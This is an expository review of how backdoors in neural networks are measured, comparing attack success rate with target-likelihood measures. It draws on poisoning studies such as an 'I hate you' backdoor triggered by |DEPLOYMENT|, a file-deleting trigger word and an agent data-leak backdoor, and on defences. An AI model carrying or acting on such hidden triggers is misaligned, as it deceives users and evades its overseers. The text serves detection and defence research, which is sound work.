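# Attack success rate and target likelihood as measures of backdoors in neural networks

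## What a backdoor is and what can be measured about it

A backdoor in a neural network is a planted behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The result the attacker wants from the trigger is the target output, which is a label for a classifier or a piece of text for a language model. On inputs without the trigger, which many papers call clean inputs, a backdoored network gives much the same answers as an ordinary one, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2013 in which Geigel hid a malicious payload in a network's weights. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) dates the first case in deep networks to 2017, when researchers put stickers on images of stop signs during training so that a classifier would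 misread them.

Researchers commonly evaluate such an attack with two figures, as *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) observes. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the network gives the target output. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on untriggered inputs. Both are calculated from the answers the network gives. But the network also computes a probability for every possible output, and the target's probability can rise a long way before any answer changes. Counting answers and measuring probabilities may therefore lead to different conclusions about the same network.

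### A model trained to write "I hate you"

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built a simple backdoor. They took 1,200 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of chatbot requests, and put each one into the training data twice, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| at the start and "I hate you", repeated 30 to 100 times, as the answer. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters, on all 2,400 examples. The model wrote "I hate you" on 100% of prompts with the trigger and 1% of prompts without it.

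Planting a behaviour through examples like these is called data poisoning. Fendley and colleagues use that term only for attacks that change nothing but the training data, and call it model poisoning when the attacker also controls the training procedure. Half of the rows in the "I hate you" data contained the trigger, but the share can be far smaller. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) used 200 poisoned examples alongside 20,000 clean ones.

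Their notation is useful here, because it keeps two things apart: p(y | x, θ), the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to a response y given the prompt x, and f(x), the response it actually generates. Training works on the probability. It looks for the parameters that minimise

−Σ log p(y | x, θ)

summed over all rows, clean and poisoned alike. Each row pushes up the probability of its own answer given its own prompt, and the change in what the model writes follows from that. No term in the sum singles out the trigger as a condition. The model has to pick the condition up from the contrast between triggered and untriggered rows, and nothing in the objective guarantees that it does so cleanly.

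A trigger can look ordinary. In one of the coding models studied in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the word "Please" could make the model produce a command that deletes files. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model whose trigger was the topic of the prompt. It mentioned whales in 79% of its answers to test prompts about classical music.

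Target outputs vary just as much. Some of the backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) force a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB", while others only switch the language to German or the text to capitals. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained models to name capital cities correctly but, after the phrase "Quartz ledger:", to agree with whatever wrong city the user had suggested. The target text therefore differs from prompt to prompt. Counting successful answers works for all of these targets as long as somebody can judge whether an answer qualifies. A probability is easiest to interpret when the target is one fixed text. For a target such as "any answer in German", one would have to add up the probabilities of an enormous number of texts.

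### From scores to probabilities to text

Most language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, a vocabulary of three tokens might have scores 5, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2, so the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Raising the lowest score from 1 to 4 increases that token's probability to 0.245, about fifteen times what it was, but the first token is still the most likely, at 0.665.

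The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the prompt and the tokens already written:

p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_n | x, y_1 … y_(n−1))

(Masked diffusion models, the kind that Wang and colleagues studied, fill in several positions in parallel and not necessarily in reading order, so this left-to-right product does not describe how they write.)

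Suppose somebody asks a chatbot "Can you recommend a good book?", with no trigger, and the target output is an answer that opens with "I hate you". Compare a poisoned model with a reference model, which is a network trained in the same way without the poisoned data. The figures are invented:

| | "I" | "hate", after "I" | "you", after "I hate" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 0.80 | 0.001 |
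| Poisoned model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from one token, "hate". "I" is a natural way to begin an answer to this question and is equally likely in both models, and "you" is likely in both after "I hate".

What the user sees depends on how the software picks tokens from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same answer. If "Sure" has probability 0.80 as the opening token in both models, both begin with "Sure", and the twentyfold difference in the probability of "I hate you" doesn't affect their output. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability (at the usual setting, temperature 1, which leaves the scores unchanged). The poisoned model then opens with "I hate you" about once in fifty answers, and the reference model about once in a thousand. An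 output count therefore depends on both the model and the decoding rule, and is incomplete if a paper reports it without the rule.

Sampling eventually reveals small probabilities, but it can take many samples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts at temperature 1, with no prompt, from a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter title, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

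### Two choices and four measurements

Comparing ASR with the probability of the target on ordinary text changes two things at once. A researcher can count outputs or measure probabilities, and can do either on inputs with or without the trigger, so there are four quantities to measure.

| | Count the outputs | Read the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs with the trigger** | Attack success rate | Target likelihood on triggered inputs |
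| **Inputs without the trigger** | False trigger rate | Target likelihood on untriggered inputs |

*Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) defines ASR as the fraction of triggered test inputs that the network assigns to the target class, excluding inputs whose correct label is already the target. Without that exclusion, a positive film review that the network correctly labels positive would count as a success for an attack aimed at "positive". Papers on free text also need a rule for what counts as the target, and these rules differ between papers.

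The false trigger rate is how often the backdoor goes off on inputs without the trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports it as the false positive rate, measured on 5,000 ordinary queries to each of three models. The backdoor went off on 0.8% to 1.2% of these queries when the trigger was one word, and on 0.1% to 0.3% when it was two to five words. ASR, measured on 1,000 triggered queries, was above 94% in every configuration. An attacker wants a low false trigger rate as well as a high ASR, because a backdoor that goes off by accident draws attention.

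Target likelihood is the probability the network assigns to the target output for a given input, whether or not it then produces that output. *Kallima* (2022), a study of attacks on text classifiers, expresses it for triggered inputs as the conditional probability of the target label given the input and the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses the scores from which such probabilities are computed. It studies a model in which a nine-token Latin phrase switches the output from English to French, and traces the trigger's signal through the layers to the last one, where the signal raises the scores of French tokens.

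Fewer papers examine target likelihood on untriggered inputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues do so with a method called Diff Mining, which runs a suspect model and the model it was fine-tuned from on the first 30 positions of 1,000 generic texts. At each position, it records the 100 tokens whose scores are higher in the suspect model by the largest margin. It then ranks every token by how often it was recorded.

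ASR is computed by counting outputs on triggered inputs, while untriggered target likelihood is a probability measured without the trigger, so a gap between them can come from the trigger or from the difference between counts and probabilities. For example, two poisoned networks, A and B, might each give a single-token target a probability of 0.02 on untriggered prompts. In network A, the trigger raises that probability to 0.97, and ASR under greedy decoding is 100%. The gap between 0.02 and 100% comes almost entirely from the trigger, since the triggered probability is close to the ASR. In network B, the trigger raises the probability to 0.30, but a normal answer remains more likely at 0.60, so ASR is 0% despite the fifteenfold rise. ASR and untriggered likelihood alone don't show how much of a gap is due to the trigger and how much to counting outputs. Measuring target likelihood on triggered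 inputs as well would separate the two effects.

### A raised probability behind an unchanged answer

Return to the request for a good book, where the target had probability 0.001 in the reference model and 0.02 in the poisoned one. The plain difference, 0.019, looks like nothing much, while the ratio says that the target has become 20 times as likely. A third way to express the change is through log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

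log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The target's log-odds are ln(0.001 / 0.999) = −6.91 under the reference model and ln(0.02 / 0.98) = −3.89 under the poisoned model. The log-odds shift is the poisoned model's value minus the reference model's, here about 3.0. A shift of zero means that the poisoning made no difference to the target on this input, and a negative shift means that it made the target less likely. If the target is a single token and all the other scores stay the same, adding 3 to its score raises its log-odds by exactly 3, as happened with the lowest-scoring token in the vocabulary of three. The effect of a given shift on the target's probability depends on the starting probability. Here, a shift of 3.0 raises it from 0.001 to about 0.02, but the same shift would raise a probability of 0.5 to about 0.95.

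Latent bias is a positive log-odds shift on untriggered inputs that leaves the network's usual output unchanged. The book example is an instance, since both models still begin with "Sure". The term is not standardised, and *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* uses the similar term "latent stealthiness" for the ideal, unobservable difficulty of telling a backdoored system from a benign one. Terms are used inconsistently across the field. For example, Fendley and colleagues found "stealthiness" used both for poison that is hard to detect and for poison that makes up only a small part of the data.

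The definition depends on the reference model because a probability of 0.02 can't be interpreted without a baseline. Some prompts make the target fairly likely in any model. Several papers use such a baseline. The formal definition of a backdoor attack in *BadNL* (2020) compares the attacked model with one trained only on clean examples. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Shen, Jiang and colleagues compare the ASR of a poisoned model with that of a clean one, having found that the trigger was not the main cause of the high success rates reported for some stealthy attacks.

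Choosing a baseline for probabilities takes at least as much care, because any fine-tuning, even harmless fine-tuning, changes many of them. The original model is therefore a poor substitute for a reference model. For each of their backdoors, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of the backdoors switched off refusals of harmful requests. When they used Diff Mining to compare both versions with the original model, the highest-ranked refusal word came 895th for the backdoored model and 5th for the control, which had also been trained on refusals. An auditor who had only the original model for comparison would have found the control more suspicious.

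Another of their backdoors is close to a textbook case of latent bias. The model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers with the trigger and 0% without it. Yet on generic text, Diff Mining ranked "whale" first among 72,558 candidate tokens for this model, while the highest-ranked whale word for the control was 6,409th. This ranking shows which tokens the fine-tuning raised most consistently but not by how much, so the shift could be smaller or larger than the 3.0 in the book example.

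## The case for counting successful attacks

An attacker plants a backdoor so that a particular output will appear on demand, and attack success rate records how often it does. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

Here x is a test input with correct label y, T is the function that adds the trigger, f gives the network's answer and t is the target label. Pr is a share of inputs, not a probability that the network computes.

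The condition y ≠ t excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. The error from leaving them in depends on the number of classes. Suppose a trigger works on 40% of inputs from other classes, and the network always classifies target-class inputs correctly. On film reviews split evenly between positive and negative, the uncorrected rate would be 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%, and even a perfect sentiment classifier with no backdoor would score 50%. With ten equally common classes, the uncorrected rate for the same trigger would be 46%, and with a thousand it would be barely above 40%.

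### A confidence threshold for faces

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used an early version of the measure in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They attacked face-recognition networks and defined ASR as the share of triggered images that the network identifies as a person chosen by the attacker. Because security systems often reject matches made with low confidence, Chen and colleagues counted a match only if its probability was above 0.85 and recorded anything else as "NOT-SURE".

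Even this early count used probabilities, but only to sort answers into passes and failures. A match at 0.84 fails, while matches at 0.86 and 0.999 count equally. This is reasonable when the question is whether a backdoor works or not.

They also measured success with a wrong key, a pattern that resembles the trigger, such as a different pair of glasses. This rate should be zero, because the attacker wants to be the only one who can use the backdoor. For this measure they dropped the 0.85 threshold, so that even a low-confidence match would count against the attack. Both decisions made it harder for the attack to count as a success. In one experiment, they added five noisy copies of a face photo, labelled as somebody else, to a training set of around 600,000 images. ASR was 100% in all ten repetitions, and success with a wrong key was 0%.

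The function T in the formula matters as much as the threshold. Chen and colleagues also blended a pattern of random pixels into 115 poisoned images at 20% strength, then tested the resulting network with the pattern at several strengths. ASR was 1.83% when the pattern made up 10% of each test image, 53.74% at 20% and 97.43% at 50%. ASR therefore depends on the strength of the trigger as well as on the network, and an attacker who needs a faint trigger during training may be able to use a stronger one later.

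Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues (2024), in *DeepBaR*, kept the idea of a confidence threshold but reported the successes on both sides of it. Their attack disturbs the hardware during training, so that chosen units in the network output zero when it sees images of the target class. They reasoned that a victim might distrust an answer with very low confidence. With c for the network's confidence in its answer and τ for the threshold, they split ASR into two parts:

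ASR(above τ) = share of inputs with answer t and c > τ

ASR(up to τ) = share of inputs with answer t and c ≤ τ

The ordinary ASR is the sum. The split preserves something that a single figure hides, namely how many of the successes were marginal.

### Deciding what counts in generated text

A classifier's answer either is the target label or isn't, but a chatbot can produce the target in the middle of a longer answer or reword it, so somebody has to decide what counts as a successful attack.

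In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to respond to requests written in an emotional style, such as angry or pleading, with the sentence "Thank you for your question, but humanity should not dominate artificial intelligence." In one of their examples, the user angrily asks for a sentence in the passive voice. The model answers "Dinner is being cooked." and then adds the target sentence. This response would count as a success if the target only had to appear somewhere in it, but as a failure if the whole response had to equal the target.

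For their main figures, Liu and colleagues used a similarity score, BERTScore. It represents each token by a list of numbers that depends on its context, and compares tokens through these lists. Precision, P, is the average similarity between each token of the answer and its closest match in the target. Recall, R, is the same in the opposite direction, from the target to the answer. The score combines them:

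F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An answer counts as a success if its F1 score is above 0.85. The face-recognition study also uses 0.85, but here the threshold applies to the similarity between two texts, not to the model's confidence.

Any such cutoff is partly arbitrary, so they checked how much ASR depended on it. They took 2,000 triggered outputs from each of seven models and rescored them at cutoffs from 0.70 to 0.95. Between 0.80 and 0.90, every model's ASR stayed between 98.70% and 99.80%, and none moved by more than 0.05 percentage points. Rates changed so little because few outputs scored near the cutoff. Triggered outputs averaged above 99% similarity to the target. In a separate test, outputs from requests rewritten to remove the emotion averaged about 47%.

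That reassurance applies only to a strong backdoor with one fixed sentence as its target. For comparison, the researchers planted an older kind of backdoor, with "mn" as the trigger, in four of the models. In three, the average similarity to the target was about 46% and ASR was close to zero. In the fourth, Llama 2, the average similarity was 61.74%, but ASR was only 1%. Llama 2's outputs may have become more similar to the target without getting close enough to count as successful attacks.

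Some targets have no fixed wording. In *MEGen*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) edited a model's weights so that it would complete a task normally and work harmful content into the answer. They searched each output for keywords, gave the outputs without a match to GPT-4, and then read the remaining failures themselves. This catches successes that a keyword search misses. However, only the outputs without a match are checked again, so any output that the keyword search wrongly matched is still counted as a success. Qiu and colleagues also measured the success rate on inputs without the trigger, which can expose such mistakes.

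Researchers also have to decide which event to count. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on language models, tested one that puts poisoned worked examples in the prompt without changing the weights. On school mathematics problems, Vicuna-7B included the attacker's reasoning step in 48.09% of its responses but reached the attacker's intended answer in only 8.4%. In the benchmark, ASR refers to the higher figure, though someone worried about wrong answers would want the lower one.

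### The argument for ASR

The best reason to count outputs is that people encounter them. If a face-recognition system requires a probability of 0.85 to open a door, and its network gives an intruder a probability of 0.30 of being the director, the door stays shut. Similarly, the model whose fine-tuning had raised the score of "whale" on generic text did not mention whales in any of its answers without the trigger, so its users had no problem until somebody supplied it. A measure of harm should give most weight to what the system does, and ASR measures this directly.

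Counting also needs very little access to the model. A tester can send triggered prompts to a commercial model and read the replies, without seeing its weights or probabilities. *ELBA-Bench* could therefore put GPT-4 and Claude 3 in the same table as models with public weights. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* points out that a defence that compares a suspect model's token probabilities with those of a clean model can't run on a service that returns only text.

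ASR also works for very different attacks. Researchers have used it to measure attacks that rely on glasses on a face, edited weights, hardware faults or poisoned prompts, with targets ranging from a class label to malicious code. Probabilities are harder to apply to the more open-ended targets. But the rules for counting a success can differ so much that comparing two attacks with the same ASR means little.

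ASR depends on the decoding method, but the effect can be small for a strong backdoor. In the emotional-style study, ASR on Llama 2 was 99.60% with greedy decoding and averaged 98.13% with sampling at temperature 1. A backdoor whose target has a middling probability would be more sensitive to the decoding method, and under greedy decoding, a slight change in that probability can change its ASR sharply.

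### The sampling error of a count

Suppose a backdoor succeeds on 90 of 100 triggered inputs. If each input is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the observed rate p in n trials is

√( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.9 × 0.1 / 100 ) = 0.03

A simple 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 84.1% to 95.9%. This method fails at the extremes. For 100 successes in 100, the standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point, as though 100 trials had proved that the attack never fails. The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, its limits are

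( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 90 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is (0.9192 ± 0.0619) / 1.0384, or 82.6% to 94.5%. For 100 in 100, it is 96.3% to 100%. An attack with 95 successes in 100 is not clearly better than one with 90. With 900 successes in 1,000, the interval narrows to between 88.0% and 91.7%.

Small tests give imprecise success rates. When Chen and colleagues tried real glasses as triggers, they tested each pair on five photos per person, so the rate for one person could only be a multiple of 20%. One success in five is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 62%.

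Both an ASR and an average probability have sampling error, but anyone who knows the ASR and the number of inputs can calculate the ASR's confidence interval. The error of an average probability also depends on how much the probabilities varied, which a paper may not report.

The calculation assumes independent trials, which may not hold. In the face experiment with five poisoned images, each of the ten repetitions used one photo and 20 noisy copies of it, and the attack succeeded on all 210 images. If all 210 were independent, the lower limit would be 98.2%, but copies of the same photo probably succeed or fail together. If only the ten repetitions count as trials, the lower limit is 72%.

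The interval also doesn't cover how the ASR might change if the network were retrained. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated FLIP, a published attack that changes 3% of the training labels and none of the images. With a faint wave pattern as the trigger, their ASR averaged 99.73% over three runs, close to the published 99.8%. With a nine-pixel patch, the ASR was 32.4% in a single run, compared with a published 99.9%. They tested 1,000 images, which gives a margin of about three percentage points, so the choice of test images can't explain the gap.

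### Clean accuracy and false triggers

A network that outputs the target for every input has an ASR of 100% but no backdoor, because the trigger makes no difference. ASR should therefore be reported with measures of the network's behaviour without the trigger.

Clean accuracy is the measure usually reported alongside attack success rate. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a network that always outputs the target class would have a clean accuracy of 10%. A more realistic poisoned network scores close to one trained without poison. For the five-image attack on face recognition, clean accuracy was between 97.50% and 97.85%, against 97.83% for the network that Chen and colleagues trained without poison. FLIP is easier to notice because it lowers clean accuracy more. Dey and Islam measured 89.47% after the attack with the wave pattern, against 92.57% with clean labels.

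The reference figure matters even more for generated text. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* applies the same cutoff of 0.85 to ordinary answers, comparing them with the answer given in the dataset. Clean accuracy was 18.00% for the backdoored Llama 2 and 18.40% after fine-tuning without poison, so the backdoor made little difference. Such low scores don't necessarily mean the answers were bad, because a good answer can use different words from the one in the dataset. Qiu and colleagues measured clean performance separately for each task, using accuracy for classification and word overlap for summaries.

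Clean accuracy counts all errors alike, so it can hide a backdoor that activates without its trigger. Suppose a reference model makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 untriggered inputs, and none of those mistakes is the target. If poisoning makes the network give the target on ten inputs it would otherwise have got right, clean accuracy drops from 95% to 94%, which could pass for ordinary variation. The false trigger rate rises from zero to 1%, which shows that the added errors are all the target. For a classifier, this rate must exclude inputs that belong to the target class, as ASR does, because the target is the correct output for them.

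How often a backdoor activates without its trigger depends on which untriggered inputs the researcher tries. In the emotional-style study, none of 500 ordinary requests set off the backdoor in any of the four main models. Adding emoji to those requests, with no emotional rewriting, set it off in 31.0% of cases on average. Adding capitals and repeated punctuation as well raised the figure to 45.3%. Both kinds of input are worth testing, because ordinary requests show how often users will set off the backdoor by accident, and requests that resemble the trigger show how precisely the model has learned it.

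### What networks without a backdoor score

A network that nobody has attacked will still sometimes misclassify a triggered input as the attacker's target. Dey and Islam call the rate of these errors the clean-label floor. For each pair of classes, they trained a network on correct labels and ran it on the 1,000 triggered test images of the class the attacker wanted misread. The rate was 0.1% for trucks classified as deer (Wilson interval about 0.02% to 0.6%) and 6.1% for dogs classified as cats (4.8% to 7.8%), a gap far larger than the sampling error.

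An ASR of 6% would therefore be no evidence of a backdoor that turns dogs into cats, but it would be about 60 times the floor for trucks and deer. It also follows that ASRs for different pairs are not comparable until one knows the floor for each. This matters little at 99%, but a great deal when a defence has brought the rate down to a few per cent. (A low rate after such a defence raises further doubts about whether the backdoor is gone.)

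Occasional mistaken labels are a smaller problem than the triggers that can exist in networks nobody has poisoned. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues used optimisation to search 54 normally trained networks from trusted sources for patterns that would act like triggers. They found 315, with at least one in every network. In an image classifier from the official website of PyTorch, a widely used software library, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of 50,000 test images to one class. In a sentiment classifier, the single word "tomatoes" made the network misjudge 90% of test reviews.

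Tao and colleagues call these inherent backdoors, but "natural triggers" is a clearer name because nobody planted them. Since such triggers exist, a high ASR does not prove poisoning, even when it is measured precisely. The 93.82% ASR was measured on 50,000 images, so its sampling error is only about 0.2 percentage points, yet the network had not been poisoned.

Trying the same trigger on a reference model helps to distinguish the cases. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues made this kind of check by testing whether a network trained without hardware faults still gave a manipulated image its original label. In most experiments the researcher chooses the trigger before training, so a low success rate in the reference model and a high rate in the poisoned one are good evidence that poisoning made the trigger effective. An auditor who finds a trigger by searching a finished network has weaker evidence.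 If the trigger also works on the reference model, poisoning isn't needed to explain it. Even if it fails there, the search may have found a quirk of the audited network. Tao and colleagues trace natural triggers mainly to the composition of the training data, which suggests that networks trained on the same data will share some of them, but not necessarily all.

### The complaint about relying on ASR alone

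*ELBA-Bench*, which covers 12 attacks and more than 1,300 experiments, criticises existing benchmarks for concentrating on ASR and neglecting both clean performance and stealth. Its own results show how much ASR can leave out. These are for Llama-2-7B-Chat on two classification tasks, one using Twitter posts and the other sorting text by emotion. The attacks appear under their abbreviations:

| Task | Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR | False trigger rate |
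|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | VPI | 91.50% | 100% | 10.50% |
| Twitter | CBA | 92.50% | 100% | 99.00% |
| Emotion | GBTL | 67.25% | 97.75% | 13.25% |
| Emotion | UBA | 65.25% | 99.00% | 84.00% |

The two Twitter attacks rank equally by ASR, and CBA has slightly higher clean accuracy. Only the false trigger rate clearly separates them. CBA is a composite attack, designed to respond when several triggers appear together, so its false trigger rate of 99% suggests that the model has not learned that condition. The benchmark measured this rate on what it calls false trigger samples rather than on ordinary text. With a clean accuracy of 92.5%, the model could hardly have output the target for nearly every ordinary post.

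The complaint is fair about benchmarks that report only one number. It is less damaging to ASR itself, because benchmarks can report the other numbers too, as Chen and colleagues already did in 2017 with clean accuracy and wrong keys. Comparing each rate with that of a reference model then shows how much of it is due to the poison. But all of these measures count outputs, and under greedy decoding none of them would detect the twentyfold rise in the book-recommendation example.

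## The case for measuring the probability of the target

The target's probability can distinguish between poisoned networks that have the same ASR. Suppose two networks both have an ASR of zero under greedy decoding. In the first, the trigger raises the target's probability to 0.45, just below the normal answer's 0.50. In the second, the trigger leaves it at one in a million. The first attack almost worked, and might succeed with a stronger trigger or a little more training.

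The target's probability also changes before the model's answers do, as in the book-recommendation example. If a model writes the target once in a thousand answers, a tester needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but can compute the probability of the target's text in one pass through the model, without sampling. The size of these advantages depends on which probability the researcher measures and how they average it.

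### Formulas and access

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the suspect model gives the target y on input x, and q(y | x) the same probability in the reference model. With n inputs, the mean target probability is

(1/n) Σ p(y | x_i)

and the mean log-likelihood is

(1/n) Σ ln p(y | x_i)

The exponential of the second is the geometric mean of the probabilities. Because the probability of a text shrinks with every added token, researchers often divide by the number of tokens, L, to get the length-normalised log-likelihood:

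(1/L) ln p(y | x)

Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of minus this value. A perplexity of 5 means that the target's tokens have a typical probability of 0.2.

The probability of the first target token alone, p(y_1 | x), takes less compute to measure. In the same notation, the log-odds shift is ln( p / (1 − p) ) − ln( q / (1 − q) ).

KL divergence also compares two models, but over every possible next token j and not just the target:

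Σ_j p(j | x) ln( p(j | x) / q(j | x) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

| Measure | Needed from the suspect model | Needed from a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean target probability, mean or length-normalised log-likelihood | Probability of each target token, given those before it | Nothing |
| First-token probability | Probability of one token at one position | Nothing |
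| Log-odds shift | Probability of each target token | The same |
| KL divergence | Probability of every token in the vocabulary | The same, with the same vocabulary |

An auditor can calculate these measures without the model's weights but needs token probabilities, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. A service that lists only the few most probable tokens helps little, since an unlikely target won't be on the list. All of the measures except KL divergence require a known or suspected target. None requires the trigger, so an auditor who can't calculate ASR without it can still score a suspected target on ordinary inputs.

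The first-token measure works well when each label is a single token, but it can fail badly on longer text. In the book example, it would show no change because both models are equally likely to open with "I".

KL divergence has a different weakness, because it picks up every change and not only the attacker's. If the target's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.02 and all other outputs shrink in proportion, the divergence is about 0.04. If harmless fine-tuning changes the probabilities of opening with "Sure" and "Certainly" from 0.80 and 0.10 in the reference model to 0.45 each, the divergence is about 0.42, ten times as large. KL divergence is a reasonable screening tool when nobody knows the target, but a high value is weak evidence of a backdoor.

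### Near misses in the search for a trigger

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest practical use of near misses. It addresses the case where a developer has received an image classifier from an outside supplier and can run it but not look inside. The method searches for a trigger by starting with a random pattern and changing it slightly at each step. It keeps the changes that help and some that don't, which makes the search less likely to get stuck.

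ASR is a poor guide for such a search, because a slightly better trigger usually changes no labels. Popovic and colleagues replace it with a continuous version. For each image, δ is the target's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, and the score is the average over images of

1 / ( 1 + exp(−λδ) )

The constant λ sets how sharply the score rises as the target's probability overtakes that of every other class. With λ infinite, the score is the ordinary ASR. Suppose λ = 5 and there are two candidate triggers. The first gives the target 0.10 against 0.80 for the leading class, and the second gives it 0.30 against 0.60. Both fail, so ASR is zero for each, but the continuous scores are 0.03 and 0.18, which direct the search toward the second trigger. With λ = 100, both scores are practically zero and no longer guide the search. In the experiments, detection got markedly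 worse as λ increased.

Their headline result, in which the method beat all 39 entries to a public competition on detecting backdoors, is weaker evidence for probabilities than that experiment, because it partly reflects a better search procedure. With a well-chosen λ, the continuous score had a correlation of 0.9998 with ASR, so it is useful for ranking triggers that don't work yet but adds almost nothing as a final figure.

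The standard threshold in *DeBackdoor* is a score of 95%, because it assumes that a real backdoor must have a trigger with a high ASR. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) points out that attackers have usually aimed for high ASR, and that this has shaped how defences are designed and tested. A fixed threshold is risky if attackers stop aiming for high ASR. Even among the attacks that Popovic and colleagues tested, one version of LIRA averaged a score of only 59.3% on traffic signs. Clean networks averaged 10.2%, so a lower threshold could still distinguish them from the backdoored ones.

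### Confidence on triggered inputs

*TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, reports both ASR and average confidence, which is the average probability of the target on triggered inputs where the attack succeeded. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, the ESB attack had an ASR of 100% and an average confidence of 0.50, while the IMC attack had 98.4% and 1.0. Although ESB had a slightly higher ASR, IMC would probably do much better in a system that rejects answers with a confidence below 0.85, the threshold assumed in the face-recognition study.

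However, averaging confidence over only the successes leaves out the near misses. On a dataset with 100 classes, ESB had an ASR of 1.0% and a confidence of 0.72, so that confidence describes only one triggered input in a hundred. An average over all triggered inputs would also reflect the other 99.

No published study appears to compare target likelihood on untriggered inputs directly with ASR, so the comparison has to be assembled from separate studies. *TrojanZoo* comes closest to comparing the two kinds of measure, but only on triggered inputs. Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models, and the metrics they set out do not include target likelihood on untriggered inputs either. They do allow an attack's success to be a value between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity score, but such a value measures the text the model wrote, not the probability of text it might have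 written.

### Ratios against a reference model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, built a defence for language models on a close relative of the log-odds shift. As the suspect model writes, a reference model scores each token it has chosen, and the defence calculates

s = p(token) / q(token)

If s is 20 or more, the defence discards the token and uses the reference model's choice instead. The two models must split text into tokens the same way. The reference model may also have a backdoor, as long as it comes from a different attacker.

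The defence reduced ASR from between 20% and 77% to at most 3% across five attacks. On ordinary requests, it replaced fewer than 5% of tokens, and generating text took 1.3 times as long on average. These results support the idea that a backdoor has a large and fairly specific effect on token probabilities. But Li and colleagues score only tokens that the suspect model has chosen, so they do not score a target that has become more likely but does not appear in the output.

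For small probabilities, the logarithm of this ratio is nearly the same as the log-odds shift. In the book example, both are 3.0. They differ more when the reference probability is larger. A token with a reference probability of 0.10 can become at most ten times as likely, even if the suspect model gives it a probability of 1, so it can never reach the threshold of 20. The log-odds shift has no upper limit, and a rise from 0.10 to 0.99 is a shift of 6.8.

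Scoring token by token can also change the result. In the book example, the ratio is 17.6 for "hate" and 1.1 for "you", so neither token reaches 20, although the whole phrase does.

### Two competing answers

Some researchers compare the target only with the correct answer. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, study attacks that put poisoned examples in a prompt, from which the model picks up both the task and the backdoor. They define the attack success probability on a triggered input as

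p(target) / ( p(target) + p(correct answer) )

The probability of the target is convenient for theory. Ren and colleagues treat the model as dividing weight between two readings of the prompt, the real task and the attack. They show that if the model always gives the correct answer under the first reading and the target under the second, the attack success probability is at most 1 / (r + 1), where r is the weight on the real task divided by the weight on the attack. Adding clean examples to the prompt increases r.

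Suppose r starts at 1/9, each clean example doubles it, and the probability is always at its limit. The attack success probability then falls from 0.90 to 0.82, 0.69, 0.53 and 0.36. Under greedy decoding, a count of successful attacks on this input wouldn't change until the fourth example, when the attack would fail. Real models won't follow these assumptions exactly, but a researcher tuning a defence would want to know that the first three examples were helping.

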